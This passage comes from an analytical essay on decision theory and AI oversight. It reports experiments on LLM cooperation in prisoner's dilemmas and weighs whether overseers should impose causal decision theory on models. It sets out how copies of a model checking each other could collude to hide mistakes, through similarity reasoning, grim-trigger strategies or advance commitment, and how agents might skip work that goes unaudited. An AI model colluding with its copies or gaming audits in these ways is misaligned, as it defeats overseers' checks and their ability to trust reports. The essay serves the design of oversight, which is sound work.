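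For comparison with Kimi, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct decision theory. Each named FDT in all 100 of its answers, although Fable often added that it preferred that family of theories more generally. This is strong evidence of what the models say when asked, but weaker evidence of how they would choose, because a model could have picked up a preference for FDT from written arguments without applying it to its own decisions.

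DTBench's attitude questions have the same limitation, even where they describe a particular decision. In the benchmark's original results, more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to EDT. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

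Their own experiments, published in August 2026, measure choices. They gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Each model answered ten times at each level of similarity. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models, including Kimi K2.6 without the special training, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, but it went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

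CDT recommends defecting at every similarity score. Kundu and colleagues propose a simple model in which an agent considering a different choice expects the other player to make the same change with a probability equal to the similarity score. In their version of the game, this favours cooperation when the score is above 50 per cent. The behaviour of the six models is therefore closer to evidential than to causal reasoning, although they began cooperating at a somewhat higher score.

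The models' written reasoning supports this. Kundu and colleagues had another model check it for 17 kinds of justification. Pursuing their own payoff was an important justification in every condition. As the score rose, more answers argued that similar reasoners will choose alike, up to 96 per cent of them. Few answers showed concern for the players' total payoff, so the models probably did not cooperate to benefit the other player.

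But an evidential reasoner should consider where the score comes from. In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which tasks the score measured agreement on, such as Newcomb-like problems, a personality test or rolls of a die. Agreement on die rolls is no evidence about what another agent will do in a prisoner's dilemma, yet the source of the score made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified the die-roll scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent.

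Three models also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. These models may be reacting to the suggestion of similarity more than to evidence about the other player. If so, they chose what EDT recommends in the main experiment without using EDT to decide.

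Models can also misjudge how similar they are to each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers rarely agreed, so they almost always defected when their similarity was scored by agreement. Their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. So an overseer cannot tell from a model's cooperation alone whether it reasons evidentially about a real similarity or believes in one that does not exist.

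Kimi K2.6 is the only model in both sets of experiments. Before the special training, its choices and its stated views both favoured alternatives to CDT. Afterwards, its reasoning in the training games favoured defection, but it kept most of the benchmark answers that had agreed only with EDT. In the report case, an overseer who relies on which theory a model says it accepts may therefore forecast the wrong report. The model's past reports would be better evidence if it wrote them under similar conditions.

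## Whether overseers should impose one theory

Overseers cannot rely on what a model says about decision theory, so they might try to train or design it to follow one theory in all its choices. The Kimi experiment suggests that training can at least push a model towards CDT. Whether overseers should do this depends only partly on which theory is correct, because an overseer may want an agent to be predictable even if that sometimes makes it choose badly.

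### Predictability

An agent with no settled decision theory is hardest to predict where the prediction matters most, because CDT and EDT disagree mainly when somebody has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. For example, an agent might reason causally about half the descriptions of the report case and evidentially about the rest, depending on wording the overseer cannot anticipate. The overseer's forecasts would then be right only about half the time, however well it knew the agent's aims. An agent that thinks the verdict is indeterminate is no easier to predict if its rule for such cases permits either report.

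Imposing one theory would remove this source of error, but the overseer would still need to know what the agent believes. CDT has an advantage because its advice in the report case does not depend on how likely the agent thinks the budget is. EDT's advice depends on how accurate the agent thinks the overseer is and how well the agent knows its own inclinations.

However, EDT's calculation can be easier for an overseer to reproduce. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it requires only records of what similar agents observed, chose and received. CDT's calculation requires the effects of each act. An experimenter can find these effects by assigning acts to agents at random, provided the predictor could not have foreseen the assignments. This difference hardly matters in the report case, because the overseer wrote the rules and already knows the effects.

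### Copies that check one another

The theories also differ on whether copies of a model would cooperate, and overseers do not always want them to. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems. MacDermott and colleagues describe proposals in which several agents police one another. These proposals rely on every agent defecting against the others. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. If the agents' decision theory lets them cooperate instead, they may collude against their overseers.

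In an invented example, an overseer asks two copies of a model to check each other's work, and each finds a mistake. Each copy gains 1 point for reporting the other's mistake and loses 10 points if its own mistake is reported.

| | The other copy reports | The other copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | −9 | 1 |
| Stay silent | −10 | 0 |

Under CDT, reporting is better by one point whatever the other copy does, so both copies report and the overseer learns of both mistakes. Under EDT, a copy that is certain the other will choose as it does expects −9 from reporting and 0 from silence, so it stays silent. Silence is still better if the chance that they choose alike is above 55 per cent. FDT also recommends silence to exact copies. An overseer who wants copies to check one another therefore has a reason to impose CDT.

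The concern is realistic. Kundu and colleagues observe that agents dealing with each other often already run on models from the same family, or even the same system. In their experiments, most models cooperated when told the other player was completely similar.

But CDT prevents this collusion only under fairly narrow conditions. If the copies check each other repeatedly, each can stay silent until the other reports it and then report every time. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe this strategy, "grim trigger", for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, a copy that breaks the silence gains 1 point now and loses 9 in every later round. Silence is then stable under CDT if each copy values the next round at more than a tenth of the current one. Copies may also cooperate if they can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with programs identical to itself is in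 equilibrium with its own copy, because changing either program would make the other defect. And if each copy cares about the other's points as much as its own, CDT recommends silence even in a single round, since a report gives the reporter 1 point and takes 10 from the other copy.

In other tasks, overseers want copies to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part of a service, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent receives points equal to the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if both chose the same. Two agents that choose 7 get 9 points each, but either could get 10 by choosing 6. Because each agent gains by going one lower than the other at every quality above 0, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 points each. Under EDT, an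 agent that expects its copy to match it chooses 7.

This example shows that agents can get a bad result even when they want almost exactly what their overseers want. Training a model to follow CDT so that its copies will report one another may therefore make those copies worse at working together. An overseer could avoid this trade-off by using a different model as the checker, since nearly all the models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected against a completely dissimilar player.

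### Losing money to a predictor

If an overseer can predict an agent, so can others. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who profits by predicting a buyer that follows CDT. The buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is 75 per cent accurate.

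| | Forecast: box 1 | Forecast: box 2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box the buyer chooses, it has only a 0.25 probability of containing the money. Buying it therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so under EDT the buyer should buy neither box.

Under CDT, the buyer uses the probabilities it assigns to the forecasts before taking account of its own choice, which are p₁ for box 1, p₂ for box 2 and p₀ for neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. By the buyer's estimate, buying that box gains at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents, on average, so it buys a box. Once it has paid, it believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

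Spencer and Wells's 2017 Frustrater case has a similar structure, but its agent cannot lose money. The usual causalist reply to the argument from wealth does not work well for the buyer. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can say that two-boxers are poorer because the predictor gave them less. But the buyer could have kept its dollar by refusing, and its willingness to buy gives other people a reason to make the offer.

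Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case so that the loss is certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that if it declines, it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. CDT therefore recommends paying the 20 cents, although the buyer could refuse both offers and lose nothing. The problem is how it will choose on Tuesday, since an agent that followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

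The seller only needs to predict the buyer's choice better than chance, which weakens an objection that a defender of CDT might raise, that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and $2.22 in the boxes and still profit. She can predict the buyer perfectly if it is a deterministic program and she has its code. The buyer could choose by tossing a coin, but CDT never requires this, and a seller who can see the toss could respond by emptying both boxes.

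Changing CDT is a more promising response. Requiring the choice to be ratifiable does not help, because no option is ratifiable. An agent that knows it will buy one box should prefer the other, and an agent that knows it will buy neither should prefer to buy one. A CDT agent that follows the plan it would have made on Monday avoids the 20-cent fee but still loses money when there is only one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer that uses several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set least favourable to it. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the buyer buys neither. An agent using this rule still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it would still report in the example with two copies, where reporting is better whatever the other copy does.

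The case therefore counts heavily against imposing standard CDT on agents that trade with outsiders, but less against causal theories in general. EDT can also lead to losses of this kind, since it can recommend giving up points to avoid seeing the balance.

### Committing before the forecast

An agent made to follow CDT may also not keep following it. Before the overseer examines it, the agent has reason to bind itself to writing full reports, and once bound, it no longer chooses its report by CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that in Newcomb's problem CDT even recommends paying for such a commitment. If the overseer is right 90 per cent of the time, binding itself would raise the agent's expected result from 10 points to 89, so it should be willing to give up as many as 79 points to do so.

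The commitment has a causal benefit only if the overseer bases its forecast on observations made after the commitment. An agent that commits on Thursday has a reason to write the full report for an overseer who examines the agent on Friday, but not for one who examined it on Wednesday. To forecast the report, an overseer would need to know whether the agent had committed, and when. This removes much of the predictability that was supposed to justify imposing CDT.

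The same reasoning weakens the argument about copies. An agent may expect an overseer to copy it and have the copies check each other. Committing to silence before the copying would cause both copies to stay silent, so each would get 0 points instead of −9. If the agent cares about what happens to the copies, CDT recommends the commitment. An original that followed CDT would then leave the overseer with two copies that conceal each other's mistakes.

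All this requires a way to make binding commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it realistic to assume that people cannot bind themselves to whatever they like. A software agent might be able to do so if it could edit its own instructions or influence its later training, so an overseer who imposes CDT has an extra reason to prevent both.

EDT is unstable in a similar way. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, EDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before seeing the boxes, but taking both after seeing them. FDT recommends one-boxing before and after, so an agent that follows it doesn't need to commit here. But an overseer can hardly impose FDT as a general theory while FDT's defenders cannot say exactly what would follow if a computation had a different output.

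### The case for leaving the theory open

A developer who wants to impose the correct theory can't rely on a consensus. PhilPapers last surveyed professional philosophers in 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 39.0 per cent of the 1,071 who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 30.8 per cent gave some other answer. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 philosophers skipped the question or did not know enough about it.

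Choosing CDT would also raise the question of what causation is. In the same survey, 37 per cent of the 892 philosophers who answered favoured an account based on counterfactuals or making a difference, 23 per cent favoured one based on physical processes, 21 per cent thought causation cannot be analysed further, and 4 per cent thought causation does not exist. These disagreements could matter when an agent bets on its own past or when it is unclear what would have happened otherwise, though they do not affect the basic report case.

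A wrong choice might also be hard to reverse. Many copies of a model could make the same mistake at once, and other people and systems might come to rely on how the model chooses. An agent might bind itself, as described above, before anyone tried to retrain it. But there is little evidence of how serious this risk is, and the researchers who trained Kimi thought that further training might easily override such a shift.

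Leaving the theory open is not entirely neutral either. Ordinary training may favour one theory even if nobody intends it to, and Oesterheld showed that the theory a grader uses to award scores can determine how an agent behaves. A developer who wants to leave the question open would have to check whether its training favours a particular theory.

A developer can also require specific behavior without endorsing a general theory. It can train an agent to write full reports, to report mistakes by its own copies and to refuse offers from anyone who profits by predicting it. If the agent reliably writes full reports, a competent overseer will predict this and grant the budget, and neither needs a view about Newcomb's problem. The rules can also require copies to report each other when checking work but to cooperate when producing it. No single theory discussed here treats those two cases differently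 if their payoffs have the same structure.

The disadvantage of rules is that they cover only the cases the developer foresaw. In a new case, the agent has to work out what to do, and its decision theory may matter again. It may also matter if the agent treats a rule as one consideration to weigh against others.

### Does the theory have to be true?

The argument from predictability requires only that the agent reliably follow some theory, even a false one, or a fixed habit. The argument about copies also doesn't depend on whether CDT is true, since the overseer wants the mistakes reported even if silence would be the rational choice for the copies. The objection from commitment likewise concerns what an agent following CDT would do, whether or not that would be right.

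Oesterheld and Conitzer use the betting case as a counterexample to standard CDT. A causalist may deny that it shows the theory to be false, but agents that accept the offer will lose money on average even if CDT is true, so whoever pays for their losses has a practical reason not to impose the theory on them.

It matters which decision theory is true when people rely on an agent to choose well on their behalf. MacDermott and colleagues argue that anyone who delegates decisions to artificial agents should be clear about what good decision-making is. If two-boxing is rational, an agent that follows EDT will sometimes give up its client's money for nothing, and if one-boxing is rational, an agent that follows CDT will sometimes miss a much larger gain. Disagreement among philosophers is therefore a reason for caution when the aim is good decisions, but it is much less relevant to an overseer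 who only wants to know what the agent will do. An irreversible choice of theory is risky for both aims, because even a true theory can make copies of an agent collude.

If Bales is right that "rational" is indeterminate between the theories, there is no uniquely true one to impose. An overseer could still have good reasons to impose one to make agents predictable, just as a country has reasons to make everyone drive on the same side of the road.

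### Incentives on which the theories agree

Overseers may be able to avoid the choice by changing the payoffs. In an illustrative version of the report case, the overseer announces that it will audit each short report with probability q, and that an audit will lower the agent's score by L points. It decides by a random draw after the agent hands in the report, so the agent knows the chance of an audit. This avoids the earlier problem that the facts did not settle how likely an audit would have been.

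Let p again be the probability that the overseer has already granted the budget. Under CDT, the values are now:

- full report: 100p − 1
- short report: 100p − qL

Under CDT, the full report is better once the expected penalty, qL, is greater than 1 point. If q is 0.03 and L is 50, the expected penalty is 1.5 points, and the full report is better by half a point. Under EDT, the full report was already better when the overseer was right 90 per cent of the time, and the penalty raises the full report's lead from 79 points to 80.5. An agent that is undecided between the theories, or thinks there is no fact about which is correct, should now write the full report because it is better under both. If agents respond by writing full reports, the overseer will rarely have to carry out an audit.

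The same method works for the copies, but there the incentive has to change EDT's advice. Suppose a random audit penalises a copy for any mistake it found but did not report. Under EDT, an exact copy would lose 9 points if both reported, so the expected penalty for silence must be more than 9. A 0.2 probability of audit and a penalty of 50 would be enough. CDT already favours reporting, and the penalty strengthens that advice.

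These arrangements fail for acts that the overseer cannot audit. If the agent knows that nobody will check a report, q is zero and CDT favours the short report again. Imperfect audits cause a similar problem. If an audit detects an inadequate report only half the time, the expected penalty in the example falls from 1.5 points to 0.75, which is less than the effort saved.

Some savings are also too large for the overseer's penalties to offset. If the full report took 10 points of effort, an audit with a probability of 0.03 would need a penalty of more than 333 points to outweigh the savings from skipping it. If the overseer can take away at most 100 points, such audits can outweigh only savings of less than 3 points. The overseer could audit more often, but if it checked nearly everything, it would have little use for forecasts. It also has no control over the payoffs that outsiders offer,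 such as the seller's two boxes.

Finally, the agent has to care about the penalty. An agent that cares only about its current run loses nothing if the overseer penalises a later one, and a model with no preference about its release will not behave well to secure it. An overseer may find this hard to detect, because an agent that follows EDT may write full reports to get the budget even if it does not care about the penalty. For the same reason, full reports under a working audit do not show which theory the agent follows, so the overseer learns little from them about what the agent would write without an audit.
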